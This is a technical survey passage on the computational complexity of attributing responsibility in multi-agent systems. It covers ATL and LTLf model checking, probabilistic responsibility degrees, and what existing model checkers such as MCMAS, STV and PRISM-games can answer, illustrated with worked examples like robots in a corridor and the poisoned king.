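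The formula in this proof, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok, has the same form as the test of whether two robots can avoid a crash. The problem remains undecidable when the responsible coalition must be minimal. The pair can avoid errors exactly when {1, 2} or one of its subsets is forward responsible for them. An algorithm for forward responsibility could use four checks to decide whether the pair can avoid errors, so no such algorithm exists for this class of models.

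### Restrictions that restore decidability

Several restrictions make the problem decidable again. One requires the coalition's members to share everything they observe, so they can be treated as a single observer.

Another is hierarchical information, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as those below. For example, a supervisor might see everything on an operator's screen, and more. The Turing machine construction fails under this condition. It needs a chain of look-alike runs in which agent 1 confuses cell 4 with the gap, agent 2 confuses the gap with cell 5, and so on along the tape. If agent 1 saw everything agent 2 sees, agent 2 would also confuse any runs that agent 1 confuses. The whole chain would then look the same to agent 2, who could not make different announcements at different cells.

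*Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2017) extends such results from single games to whole formulas. Model checking is decidable for a class of models if two conditions hold. An algorithm must be able to decide, for models in the class, whether a coalition can achieve a given temporal goal against everyone else, and each model must remain in the class when play starts from a later state. The model-checking algorithm evaluates the innermost strategic claims first, marks the states where they hold and works outwards. This covers the negative claims in minimality and cases where the ranking of the agents changes during play.

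A decidable check can still be intractable. Berthon and colleagues prove that model checking is (k+1)-EXPTIME-complete for hierarchical cases of Strategy Logic, a more expressive relative of ATL. The number k measures how intricately the formula combines claims about strategies, and the running time grows as a tower of k + 1 exponentials.

A third restriction is that all actions are public, as in a card game where the deal is secret but every card is played face up. Agents may start with private information but cannot gain more during play.

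Another option is to restrict the strategies. Malvone considers memoryless strategies too weak and strategies with unlimited memory too strong to describe what agents can do, and discusses "natural" strategies instead. These are ordered lists of rules, such as "if the light has ever been red, brake", with a limit on their total length. Model checking the version of ATL that uses natural strategies is PSPACE-complete, even with hidden information and rules that refer to the past. An agent would then be responsible only if a plan within that limit would have prevented the outcome.

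### Responsibility with hidden information and no memory

Yazdanpanah and colleagues avoid undecidability by using memoryless uniform strategies. Their definitions otherwise follow the earlier pattern. A responsible coalition is a minimal one that can avoid the bad states forever, either from a given state (forward responsibility) or from some state on the history that led to the bad states (backward responsibility).

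In their main example, four leaders can each drop a pill into a king's wine. N's pill contains 1 g of poison and E's 3 g, while W's contains 3 g of antidote and S's 5 g. A gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, and 4 g of either left over is fatal. N and E choose first, then W and S, and nobody sees what the others do. All four drop their pills, which leaves 4 g of antidote, and the king dies.

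No leader could have saved him alone. The backward responsible coalitions are {N, S}, {E, S}, {W, S} and {N, E, W}. For example, if N and S had both held back, at most 3 g of either substance could have remained. N, E and W could have saved him if E had been the only one of the three to drop a pill, because the wine would then have held 3 g of poison, or 2 g of antidote if S added his.

The paper's one complexity theorem is that deciding whether a given coalition Γ is backward responsible for an outcome φ, given a model and a history, is Δ₂-complete. The outcome φ may itself be an ATL formula. Yazdanpanah and colleagues prove the upper bound by calling an ATL model checker 1 + k(1 + |Γ|) times, where k is the length of the history. For a coalition of four and a history of ten states, that is 51 calls.

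The lower-bound proof starts with a model and a formula Φ that is hard to check, and adds a new starting state in front of the model. A new agent controls this state and can either wait there forever or let the game begin. If the game has begun, the agent is responsible for Φ exactly when Φ is true, since it could have waited. Checking responsibility is therefore hard in this proof only because checking whether Φ is true is hard.

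This proof does not apply to an outcome that anyone can observe from the state, such as a crash, but the problem is still NP-hard. We can show this by adding a first state to the inspector's game where the robot can either crash at once or start the game. If it crashes at once, it is responsible exactly when the list of clauses is satisfiable.

The definition has a further complication in a variant of the king's story where N holds back and the other three drop their pills, leaving a fatal 5 g of antidote. After the first round the wine held 3 g of poison, so either W or S could have saved the king by holding back. Under the definition, {W} and {S} are now each responsible, although W and S knew no more than in the original story, where neither was responsible alone. Baier and colleagues' objection, that a strategy should have to work from every state the agent considered possible, applies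 here.

The variant also shows that the paper uses two versions of minimality. The definition excludes a coalition if a smaller part of it could have prevented the outcome at any point in the history, which leaves only {W} and {S}. The paper's translation into ATL compares coalitions only at the same state, so it also counts the four coalitions from the original story, which are each minimal at the start. The complexity is the same for both versions, but a tool would have to implement one or the other.

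### Why written-out game trees remain easy

Baier and colleagues obtain a polynomial-time result even though their agents have imperfect information and perfect recall. This is consistent with the results above because their coalitions pool information and their input is a tree already written out in full.

Splitting the robot in the inspector's game into two shows what pooling contributes. Robot 1 sees the clause and picks an entry. Robot 2 learns only which variable to set. The game tree is small, and memory doesn't matter because each robot acts only once. Without pooling, the robots have a safe strategy exactly when the clauses are satisfiable, so the problem is NP-hard even when the tree is written out in full. With pooling, robot 2 knows which entry robot 1 picked and can always set the variable to match.

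When a game is given as a graph, a coalition that pools its observations acts as a single observer, and the problem is decidable but can still take exponential time. Giving the game as a finite tree avoids this exponential time because the tree already lists every possible history. However, the tree may be exponentially larger than the graph, and a game that never ends has no finite tree.

The table gives the cost of model checking ATL under each set of assumptions, except where it names a different problem.

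| Model | What agents see | Memory | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All states and transitions listed | everything | makes no difference | P-complete | Laroussinie and colleagues |
| States listed, moves given as sets of states | everything | makes no difference | Δ₂-complete | Laroussinie and colleagues |
| States listed, transitions given by rules | everything | makes no difference | Δ₃-complete | Laroussinie and colleagues |
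| Program with variables, "next state" operator only | everything | makes no difference | PSPACE-complete | van der Hoek and colleagues |
| Program with variables | everything | makes no difference | EXPTIME-complete | van der Hoek and colleagues |
| All states and transitions listed | part | none | Δ₂-complete | Malvone |
| The same, for backward responsibility of a named coalition | part | none | Δ₂-complete | Yazdanpanah and colleagues |
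| All states and transitions listed | part | rule lists of limited length that refer to the past | PSPACE-complete | Malvone |
| The same, for one player forcing a goal against one opponent | part | perfect recall | EXPTIME-complete | Berthon and colleagues |
| All states and transitions listed, hierarchical information | part | perfect recall | decidable | Berthon and colleagues |
| All states and transitions listed, no further restriction | part | perfect recall | undecidable | Malvone |
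| Finished game tree, for responsibility of a named coalition | part, pooled within the coalition | perfect recall | polynomial time | Baier and colleagues |

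## What does it cost when the outcome is a temporal or probabilistic property?

So far, the outcome has usually been a bad state, such as a crash. Many requirements, such as "every request is eventually answered", instead concern a whole run, and no single state shows whether the run meets them. Others concern the probability of an outcome. For such requirements, the complexity of checking responsibility depends largely on how much of the agents' behaviour the input specifies.

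### Temporal outcomes

Linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf) is a language for requirements on whole runs. A trace is a finite sequence of steps, each listing the facts true at that step. The basic temporal operators are X and U. Xφ means that there is a next step and φ is true there, and φ U ψ means that ψ is true now or at some later step and φ is true until then. Two common abbreviations are Fφ, which means that φ is true now or at some later step, and Gφ, which means that φ is true from now until the end. The requirement about requests is G(request → F answer), which is false if the trace ends with a request still unanswered.

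*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) uses this logic to define the responsibility of a single agent acting in an environment. In its example, a robot looks after a plant. At each step the robot decides whether to water the plant, and then the environment determines whether it rains. The robot's strategy specifies what to do after each sequence of weather and must eventually stop. A second LTLf formula, the environment specification E, restricts which weather sequences are possible.

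They define three kinds of responsibility for an outcome φ:

- The robot is actively responsible if its strategy makes φ true whatever the environment does within E, and φ was avoidable.
- It anticipates weak passive responsibility if φ occurs against some environment strategy, and the robot has another strategy that would avoid φ against the same one.
- It anticipates strong passive responsibility if, in addition, that other strategy is at least as good at avoiding φ against every environment strategy that E allows.

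The weak notion uses the same test as Baier and colleagues' causal responsibility, with the environment in place of the other agents. The strong notion is new and removes an excuse, because the robot had an option that was at least as good in every case.

Each kind of responsibility corresponds to a type of strategy that program synthesis researchers had already studied. A strategy is winning for a goal if it achieves the goal against every environment strategy. It is dominant if it achieves the goal against every environment strategy that leaves the goal achievable. It is best-effort if no other strategy does at least as well against every environment strategy and better against at least one. The robot is actively responsible for φ exactly when its strategy is winning for φ and φ was avoidable. It anticipates weak passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not dominant for avoiding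 φ, and strong passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not best-effort for avoiding φ. The algorithm therefore only has to check whether a given strategy is of the relevant type, which can be easier than finding such a strategy.

### One formula through the construction

Let φ be "the plant stays dry", or G ¬(water ∨ rain). The robot's strategy is to do nothing in the morning and the afternoon and then stop, and E says that it never rains. To decide whether the robot is actively responsible, the algorithm looks for a trace on which φ fails:

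1. It translates ¬φ, which is F(water ∨ rain), into a finite automaton. This is a machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts it if it ends in a final state. Here it has two states, "dry" (the start) and "wet" (final), and moves from dry to wet at the first step with water or rain.
2. It translates E into a second automaton and deletes the states from which the environment can no longer keep E true. Only rainless steps remain.
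3. It translates the strategy into a third automaton, which accepts only traces that the strategy can produce.
4. It combines the three into one automaton that accepts a trace only if all three do, and searches for a path to a final state.

There is no such path, because the strategy rules out watering and E rules out rain, so the strategy is winning for φ. The algorithm then repeats the search without the strategy's automaton and finds a trace on which the robot waters the plant. The outcome was avoidable, so the robot is actively responsible for it.

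If E allows rain, the first search finds a rainy trace, and the robot is no longer actively responsible. To test for weak passive responsibility, the algorithm searches for two traces at once. The first must follow the strategy and end dry, and the second must end wet. The weather may differ between them only after the robot's choices have differed. In one such pair, no rain falls in either trace, and the robot waters only in the second, in the morning. The robot therefore anticipates weak passive responsibility.

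The test for strong passive responsibility requires solving a game. A best-effort strategy must guarantee the agent's goal wherever the agent could guarantee it, and must leave at least one way of reaching the goal wherever it is possible but can't be guaranteed. Here the robot could guarantee a wet plant by watering it, but its strategy may end with the plant dry, so the robot anticipates strong passive responsibility too.

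### Why the strong notion costs more

The difference in complexity comes from the size of the automata. For a formula with n parts, a nondeterministic automaton, which can guess how the trace will continue, may need about 2ⁿ states. Guessing is harmless when the algorithm only searches for a trace. In a game, however, the opponent could wait for the guess and then make it wrong, so the algorithm needs a deterministic automaton, which may have about 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. For n = 5, the nondeterministic automaton may need about 32 states and the deterministic one more than four billion.

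An algorithm can search the nondeterministic automaton piece by piece without storing it all. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that checking active or weak passive responsibility is PSPACE-complete in the length of φ. Checking strong passive responsibility is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. All three checks are 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of E, because the algorithm must work out what the environment can enforce. They are polynomial in the size of the strategy. In the worst case, running time grows faster with the length of the assumptions about the environment than with the length of the outcome's description, except when checking strong passive responsibility.

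### Excuses before and after the event

The two passive notions differ if the plant instead dies on the first morning unless it gets water from exactly one source, the robot or the rain. Watering saves the plant only if no rain falls, and holding back saves it only if it rains, but the robot has to choose before it knows which will happen. Neither choice dominates the other, so both are best-effort. Either way, the robot anticipates weak but not strong passive responsibility for the plant's death.

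De Giacomo and colleagues note that dominant strategies rarely exist for LTLf goals, so weak passive responsibility is often unavoidable. Best-effort strategies always exist, and if there is a dominant strategy, every best-effort strategy is dominant. They therefore recommend that an agent always choose a best-effort strategy for avoiding the bad outcome.

After the event, the algorithm also receives the history. The history records what the weather did, but not what it would have done if the robot had acted differently. The definition therefore requires only that the robot could have avoided the outcome under some environment strategy consistent with the history. Suppose the robot did not water the plant, no rain fell and the plant died. The robot is weakly responsible, because the weather might have stayed dry if the robot had watered. The same history also fits an environment in which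 it rains exactly when the robot waters, and in that environment the robot could not have saved the plant.

For strong responsibility after the event, the paper's definition and algorithm give different results in this case. The definition compares strategies over all the weather that E allows. Holding back would have been right if it had rained, so the robot is not strongly responsible. The algorithm first adds the history to E, which leaves only environments where no rain falls after the robot holds back. In those environments, holding back always fails and watering sometimes works, so the robot counts as strongly responsible.

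The same thing happens after every history that ends in φ. The strategy actually used fails against every environment that fits the history, so any alternative that could have succeeded counts as better. Strong responsibility therefore reduces to weak responsibility. The paper's proof that strong attribution is 2EXPTIME-complete in φ and E relies on this reduction, so it does not establish the result for the definition as stated.

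### Anticipating responsibility for a plan

A plan is simpler than a strategy because it is a sequence of actions fixed in advance. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, study agents who must each choose a plan without knowing the others' plans. Each agent knows what everyone can do but may be unsure of the starting state. An agent anticipates responsibility for an outcome if its plan would make it responsible under at least one combination of a starting state it considers possible and plans the others could choose.

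In their example, two vehicles approach a junction, and at each step a vehicle moves or waits. They collide if both move at the same step before either has crossed. Vehicle 1 does not know whether vehicle 2 has already crossed. If they collide, vehicle 1 is passively responsible, since it could have waited for one step. But vehicle 2 might also wait and then move at the same step as vehicle 1, so any plan in which vehicle 1 moves could make it responsible for a collision. The only two-step plan without this risk is to wait twice, and vehicle 1 is then actively responsible for not getting across.

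Parker and colleagues add a third notion, contributive responsibility, for cases where neither active nor passive responsibility applies. For example, three men push a car off a cliff when two would have been enough. No man alone forced the outcome or could have prevented it by stepping back. Each is contributively responsible because he belongs to a pair whose actions guaranteed the outcome, while his partner's actions alone did not.

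If an outcome occurred but was avoidable, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. The actions of all agents together guarantee the outcome, but because it was avoidable, it is not guaranteed when no agent's action is fixed. So if we remove the agents' actions one by one, the guarantee must disappear at some step, and the agent whose action was removed at that step is contributively responsible.

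An agent who anticipates contributive responsibility also anticipates passive responsibility, because the others might act in a way that makes its choice decisive. For example, a man who plans to push might find that only one other man pushes. So if every agent chooses a plan with no anticipated passive responsibility for a bad outcome, that outcome will not occur unless it was unavoidable. The agents do not need to communicate. But such plans may not exist. In the warehouse corridor, each robot anticipates passive responsibility for a crash whichever side it picks, because the other robot may pick a side that leads to a crash.

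Checking whether a given plan carries anticipated passive responsibility is NP-complete. A "yes" answer has a short proof consisting of a starting state, plans for the other agents and an alternative plan for the agent in question. An algorithm simulates the given plan and the alternative, keeping the starting state and the other agents' plans fixed, and checks that the outcome occurs only under the given plan. This takes polynomial time, even though the model describes its states compactly with variables, because each simulation lasts only as long as the plan. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) reports a similar drop to NP-completeness for LTLf when the length of traces is bounded.

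The hardness proof uses a single agent who can set the variables of a Boolean formula to true, one per step, or press a "fail" button. Its plan is to press the button. The outcome is that the agent pressed the button or the formula ended up false, which the agent could have avoided exactly when the formula is satisfiable. (The outcome as printed lacks the negation and evaluates the formula at the start of the run, before the agent has set any variables. The argument works once both points are corrected.)

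Anticipating contributive responsibility is also NP-complete, since it is equivalent to anticipating passive responsibility. Attributing contributive responsibility after the event may be harder, because the algorithm must find a suitable group for the actual plans. Parker and colleagues show that this attribution problem is in Σ₂ and that anticipating active responsibility is in Δ₂, but they do not prove matching lower bounds for either.

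They also outline how existing planning software could check for passive responsibility. The planner receives two copies of the world. The agent follows its intended plan in the first copy and acts freely in the second, while all other agents must act identically in both. The planner's goal is to make the outcome occur in the first copy but not in the second. They leave a full implementation to future work. Their input language, PDDL, does not allow nested temporal operators, so it cannot express every LTLf outcome.

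### Outcomes with a probability

Mu and Najib study games in which the agents' joint move determines only the probabilities of the next states. Their logic, PATL-SR, extends a probabilistic version of ATL with terms for rewards and degrees of responsibility. Its temporal outcomes have a time limit, such as "a crash within two steps". Their algorithm needs a strategy profile (one strategy for each agent) to compute a degree of responsibility.

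In their example, two vehicles meet at an icy junction. Each can brake or drive on, and they crash if neither stops. Braking fails with probability 0.2 for vehicle 1 and 0.6 for vehicle 2. Suppose that both drive on. For each coalition, the algorithm keeps the members' strategies fixed and computes the lowest crash probability that the other agents could have achieved:

| Vehicles whose strategy stays fixed | Lowest possible crash probability |
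|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| vehicle 1 | 0.6 |
| vehicle 2 | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value, the average increase in this probability when the agent joins. Vehicle 1 raises it by 0.48 if it joins first and by 0.8 if it joins second, so its degree is 0.64. For vehicle 2 the increases are 0.08 and 0.4, so its degree is 0.24. Vehicle 1 has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. The degrees add up to 0.88, and the other 0.12 is the risk that would have remained even if both vehicles had braked.

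Mu and Najib call this backward responsibility, but they calculate it from the strategy profile, regardless of what happened on a particular run. If both vehicles brake and still slide into each other, both have a responsibility degree of 0.

A PATL-SR formula can express the claim that vehicle 1's degree of responsibility for a crash at the next step is at most 0.5. To evaluate it, the algorithm goes through the coalitions one at a time. Once a coalition's strategies are fixed, the other agents' choices form a Markov decision process, a model in which a single controller chooses actions with random results. Standard methods find the lowest crash probability the controller can achieve in polynomial time. There are exponentially many coalitions, but the algorithm stores only a running total, so polynomial memory is enough. An earlier result covers the rest of the logic, so model checking PATL-SR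 is in PSPACE. Mu and Najib do not show that the problem is PSPACE-hard.

The argument relies on memoryless strategies, which here may choose actions at random. Fixing such a strategy does not enlarge the model. A strategy with memory would require a copy of each state for every memory setting. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites the result that model checking probabilistic ATL is undecidable if agents have unlimited memory and see only part of the state. That result does not apply directly to Mu and Najib's agents, because they see the whole state.

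Memoryless strategies can be worse than strategies with memory when there is a time limit. Suppose a guard must keep a door shut for two minutes. While the guard holds the door, it opens with probability 0.1 each minute. If the guard leaves, the door stays shut for one more minute and then opens. The best plan is to hold the door for the first minute and then leave, which gives a risk of 0.1. A memoryless guard cannot tell the first minute from the second, so the best option is to hold the door for both minutes, with a risk of 0.19.

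The standard methods allow strategies that count steps, so they would return 0.1 instead of the 0.19 the definition requires. The PSPACE proof therefore has a gap. Mu and Najib acknowledge that properties with a time limit may require memory, and leave agents with finite memory to future work.

Mu and Najib also study how agents would behave if they wanted to avoid responsibility, using a parametric model. Each agent's utility is its expected reward minus a multiple of its degree of responsibility. The model replaces every choice probability with a variable, so transition probabilities become polynomials. A Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its strategy alone, is a solution to a system of equations and inequalities. Mu and Najib conclude that computing an equilibrium takes polynomial memory if the outcome is to reach or avoid certain states. Their proof assumes that the outcome's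 probability is linear in each agent's choice probabilities. This can fail when a run returns to the same state, since an agent who chooses an action with probability x at each visit chooses it on both of two visits with probability x².

### What must be fixed in advance

The three approaches require different amounts of information before the check can start. The last row of the table gives the complexity of finding a strategy when none is given. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024) took this result from work on synthesis for *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, an earlier version of their paper.

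| Given in advance | Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| one agent's plan | could the plan lead to passive responsibility? | NP-complete |
| one agent's strategy | could it lead to weak passive responsibility? | PSPACE-complete in the outcome, 2EXPTIME-complete in E |
| one agent's strategy | could it lead to strong passive responsibility? | 2EXPTIME-complete in both |
| every agent's memoryless strategy | is an agent's degree of responsibility below a limit? | in PSPACE, according to Mu and Najib |
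| no plan or strategy | find a winning, dominant or best-effort strategy, if one exists | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Checking a given strategy is polynomial in the strategy's size, but a strategy built from a deterministic automaton may itself be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

Choosing a plan also appears harder than checking one. To avoid passive responsibility, an agent needs a plan that is safe from every starting state it considers possible, whatever plans the other agents follow. Whether such a plan exists is a question of the form ∃∀, which places it in Σ₂. Parker and colleagues leave the exact complexity of finding such plans open.

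## Which multi-agent model checkers can answer responsibility questions?

Model checkers for ATL and related logics include MCMAS, STV, VITAMIN and PRISM-games. None of their published descriptions lists a responsibility operator. To find out who is responsible for a crash, a user has to translate the question into queries about what coalitions can enforce, and then combine the answers. More specialised tools answer such questions directly. One from Dresden computes shares of responsibility in transition systems, and Tamarin, a verifier for security protocols, checks accountability.

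### Translating the question

As the warehouse example showed, a single ATL formula can express forward responsibility. Backward responsibility of a coalition C takes more work because the question concerns a recorded run. Model checkers normally evaluate a formula at the starting state, so the query itself has to pick out a later one. Let at_s be a condition that is true only in state s, and let AG mean "in every reachable state". For each state s on the run before the crash, the user asks:

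AG (at_s → ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G ¬crash)

If at least one answer is yes, C could have prevented the crash at some point on the run. The user then repeats the queries for each coalition formed by removing one member of C. If all of those answers are no, C is backward responsible.

In the warehouse run that goes from the depot to the crossing, the standoff and then the crash, the three queries for robot 1 return no, yes and no. For the empty coalition they all return no, because a crash is still possible from each of the three states. Six queries therefore show that robot 1 is responsible.

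When agents have only partial information, the answer also depends on how the tool defines "can avoid". *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues, 2022) describes two conventions. The objective convention requires a strategy to work only from the actual state, while the subjective convention requires it to work from every state that any member of the coalition considers possible. Baier and colleagues reject the objective convention for responsibility, as their objection about matching pennies showed. The subjective convention also differs from their definition, because their coalitions pool what the members know. To reproduce pooling, the modeller has to replace the coalition with a single agent who sees everything its members see, which requires a new model for each coalition.

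The shortcut for checking minimality also fails under the subjective convention. Suppose a valve is leaking. Engineer 1 knows this and can close it alone. Engineer 2 cannot tell the leak from a fire, which only engineer 3 can put out. Engineer 3 cannot tell the leak from a power cut, which only engineer 2 can fix. All three can handle every case together, but each pair fails in some case that one of its members considers possible. The shortcut tests only the pairs, so it would accept the trio as minimal even though engineer 1 alone is enough. To be safe, the user has to test every subset, and a coalition of n agents has 2ⁿ subsets.

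### What one formula cannot express

In ATL, a user has to specify each coalition explicitly, so checking whether Bob, one of 30 agents, belongs to some responsible coalition means writing or generating a separate test for each of the 2²⁹ coalitions that contain him.

Quantified coalition logic has an operator for "some coalition with property P can achieve φ in the next step", where P might be "contains Bob and has at most five members". Catta, Galimullin and Murano (2025) note in *First-Order Coalition Logic* that this logic can express exactly what ordinary coalition logic can, but with formulas that may be exponentially shorter. A model checker still has to search for the coalition.

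Their own logic, first-order coalition logic, quantifies over actions instead of coalitions, so it does not solve Bob's problem. However, it can express the causal test, which ATL cannot, because ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ always leaves the other agents free to do anything. Suppose that in the corridor robot 1 swerved left, robot 2 swerved right, and they crashed. Leaving out the dispatcher, who has no choice there, robot 1 is causally responsible if this formula is true:

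((left, right)) crash ∧ ∃x ((x, right)) ¬crash

The first half is true if the actual moves lead to a crash. The second is true if robot 1 had a move that would have avoided the crash while robot 2 still swerved right. Model checking this logic is PSPACE-complete. Its formulas describe single steps, so a longer run needs nested operators.

Strategy Logic extends the idea to whole strategies. Malvone explains that its formulas use variables for strategies and bind agents to them. A user can then state that for every strategy of robot 2, robot 1 has a strategy that avoids the crash.

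### What the four tools accept

| Tool | Input | Formulas | Information and memory | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS | program in its own language, ISPL | ATL and knowledge; Strategy Logic in the MCMAS-SLK version | full or partial information; no memory if partial | symbolic |
| STV | text file | ATL | partial information, no memory | explicit, with model reductions |
| VITAMIN | concurrent game structure | 12 logics in October 2025 | depends on the logic | one verifier per logic |
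| PRISM-games | program with probabilistic commands | probabilistic relatives of ATL | full information, with memory | explicit for concurrent games |

MCMAS, one of the oldest and most widely used multi-agent model checkers, stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that can represent very large sets compactly. In *VITAMIN*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) criticise MCMAS as hard to install and to extend with new logics, and STV for its narrow range of logics and thin documentation.

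STV specialises in hidden information. *STV+Reductions* (2023) describes a version that generates the full state graph and can shrink it before the check, for example by partial-order reduction, which leaves out redundant orderings of independent actions. When a coalition has a winning strategy, STV can display it, so the user also learns what the coalition should have done. *STV+AGR* (2022) describes another version, which checks a system one component at a time and replaces the other components with automatically generated abstractions.

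VITAMIN runs in a web browser and is designed for users without training in formal methods. Users enter the agents, states, actions and transitions one at a time, VITAMIN draws the resulting graph, and users then enter a formula. Ferrando and Malvone publish no running times. They argue that a comparison would mean little because VITAMIN can incorporate other tools' algorithms. They suggest that it could switch from explicit to symbolic methods at 50 states and to abstraction at 100, though MCMAS handles far larger models. *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025) reports that VITAMIN supports 12 logics and adds a verifier for real-time properties.

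PRISM-games handles probabilistic outcomes. Its input language is a probabilistic extension of Reactive Modules, the language used in the EXPTIME result for models written as programs. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), the tool builds the whole game from the program before checking it, so even a short program can exhaust the computer's memory.

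A user could use PRISM-games and some arithmetic to reproduce Mu and Najib's figures for the icy junction. For each of the four sets of vehicles, the user writes those vehicles' actual choices into the model and asks for the lowest crash probability that the remaining players can achieve. The user then averages the increases in this probability by hand to get each vehicle's degree of responsibility. With ten vehicles, this would take 1,024 queries.

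Plain ATL is too weak for temporal outcomes such as unanswered requests. The claim that a coalition can ensure that every request is eventually answered, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G(request → F answer), needs ATL\*, which allows any combination of temporal operators after the coalition. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a symbolic model checker for this logic on both infinite and finite runs. The paper reports that the tool outperforms earlier ones on infinite runs and that checking finite runs is substantially faster. The faster checking helps with responsibility questions about a task that ends, such as one delivery.

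### Upper and lower bounds for hidden information

Hidden information makes exact checks computationally demanding or impossible, so several tools compute bounds instead. They get an upper bound by assuming that the agents see everything. If a coalition could not have prevented the crash even then, it could not have done so with less information. The ordinary backward loop can check the full-information case quickly.

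A stricter version of the backward loop gives a lower bound. It keeps a group of states that look alike to the coalition only if one joint move is safe in all of them. Any strategy it finds is uniform, but it may miss some uniform strategies. In the inspector's game, for example, the robot can reach the switch for x after picking either "x" or "not x", and the two states look the same to it. No single setting is safe in both, so the loop discards them. It does this even for the three clauses that the robot can handle by setting both variables to true and never picking "not x". The upper bound is then yes and the lower bound no, which leaves the question open. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) develops approximations for agents without memory, and STV includes a check of this type.

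C is responsible if it had the power to prevent the outcome and no smaller coalition did. To show this, the lower bound has to succeed for C, and the upper bound has to fail for each smaller coalition. If either check is inconclusive, C may meet only one of the two conditions.

Ferrando and Malvone (2021), in *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information*, take on the undecidable case, where agents also remember everything. Their procedure works in three steps:

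1. It looks for two states that a relevant agent cannot tell apart and makes two smaller models, each without one of them. It repeats this until no such pair is left, so that the agents have full information in every submodel.
2. It checks the strategic claims on two versions of each submodel. In the pessimistic version, leaving the submodel counts as failure. In the optimistic version, it counts as success. A yes in the pessimistic version and a no in the optimistic one both carry over to the original model.
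3. It marks these results in the original model and replaces any remaining claim about a coalition with a claim about all runs or about some run. An ordinary temporal model checker can then decide these. If neither version settles the matter, the answer is "unknown".

The example is a Mars rover that cannot see which of three components a mechanic has checked before the mission. The tool, which calls MCMAS, took 0.2 seconds to show that the rover and mechanic together can guarantee that the mission succeeds, but that the rover alone cannot, since the mechanic may refuse to cooperate. A third check, on the mechanic alone, would show whether the pair is forward responsible for a failed mission. With 300 states, the tool needed about ten minutes.

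Ferrando and Malvone also ran the procedure on 10,000 random models for each level of hidden information and got a definite answer for almost 80% of them. The rate was about the same at every level, including the level with no hidden information, where an ordinary check would answer every case. The shape of the model and the formula therefore seems to cause many of the "unknown" results. No standard collection of such models existed, so the rate on realistic systems may differ.

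Some questions have more than two possible answers. In *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) let an outcome take values such as "high", "some" or "no" pollution. For the two factories, a user could then ask for the lowest pollution level that a coalition can guarantee. The researchers translate such questions into ordinary ATL checks for tools like MCMAS, and the amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of values.

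### ThreeBallot, a case study

Another way to handle a large model is to replace it with a smaller one in which the coalition has the same abilities. Belardinelli and colleagues prove when such a replacement, called a bisimulation, is safe for agents with partial information and no memory. They also correct their earlier definition, which was too weak to preserve ATL formulas.

They test the method on ThreeBallot, a voting system that does not use cryptography. Each voter fills in three strips, marking the chosen candidate on two of them and every other candidate on one. The strips then go on a public board. The attacker is one of the voters and wants to find out how another person voted.

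The full model copies all strips onto the board in random order. A second model first sorts each voter's strips. A third also replaces the board with a count of the marks for each candidate. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that the attacker has the same abilities in all three, provided that the property mentions only how people voted. They then used MCMAS 1.3.0 to check anonymity, meaning that the attacker never knows another person's vote:

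| Voters, candidates | Full model | Sorted strips | Counts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 3.3 × 10⁸ states, 9.7 s | 1.1 × 10⁷ states, 18.9 s | 1.6 × 10⁵ states, 0.4 s |
| 2, 4 | 8.8 × 10⁹ states, 3,200 s | no result in 2 hours | 4.6 × 10⁶ states, 1.6 s |
| 4, 2 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ states, 440 s | 4.0 × 10¹¹ states, 323 s | 7.8 × 10⁶ states, 1.3 s |
| 9, 2 | not reported | not reported | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ states, 140 s |

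The number of states is a poor predictor of a symbolic tool's running time. With two voters and three candidates, sorting the strips removed about 97% of the states but doubled the running time. Belardinelli and colleagues suspect that MCMAS's variable order works poorly for the sorted model and makes its decision diagrams larger.

Coercion resistance is closer to responsibility than anonymity is, because it concerns strategies rather than knowledge. It holds when the attacker has no strategy for finding out the vote. MCMAS was less reliable on this property, and both of its options for uniform strategies produced some inconsistent results or crashes. With two candidates and three or four voters, the check crashed on both larger models. Belardinelli and colleagues instead used the upper bound, which gives the attacker full information, and checking the full model with four voters then took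 1,292 seconds. The check found no such strategy, which settled the question because an attacker with less information could not have one either.

The printed formula also cannot be the one that MCMAS checked. It requires only that the attacker can reach a state where, if the results are out and the person has voted, the attacker knows the vote. The initial state meets this condition because nobody has voted yet, but MCMAS reported that the formula was false.

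This method has another limitation for responsibility, because its proof covers only the attacker and so does not justify using the smaller model to check what other coalitions could have done. To test whether a coalition is minimal, the modeller needs a reduction that is safe for that coalition and for every smaller one that the test considers. Belardinelli and colleagues constructed their reduction by hand. STV can check a proposed reduction automatically, but the user still has to supply both models and the relation between their states.

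## How hard is responsibility defined through actual causes?

The definitions so far start from what agents could have done. Another line of research first determines which events caused an outcome and then measures how much each one mattered. Its standard definition of an actual cause comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern modified it again in 2015. The three versions sometimes identify different causes for the same outcome, and they differ in computational complexity.

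### Two stones and one bottle

A structural causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from the other variables and from background conditions called the context. The equations contain no cycles, so an algorithm given the context can compute all the values one after another. To find out what would have happened if a variable had taken a different value, the algorithm replaces that variable's equation with the new value and recomputes the rest.

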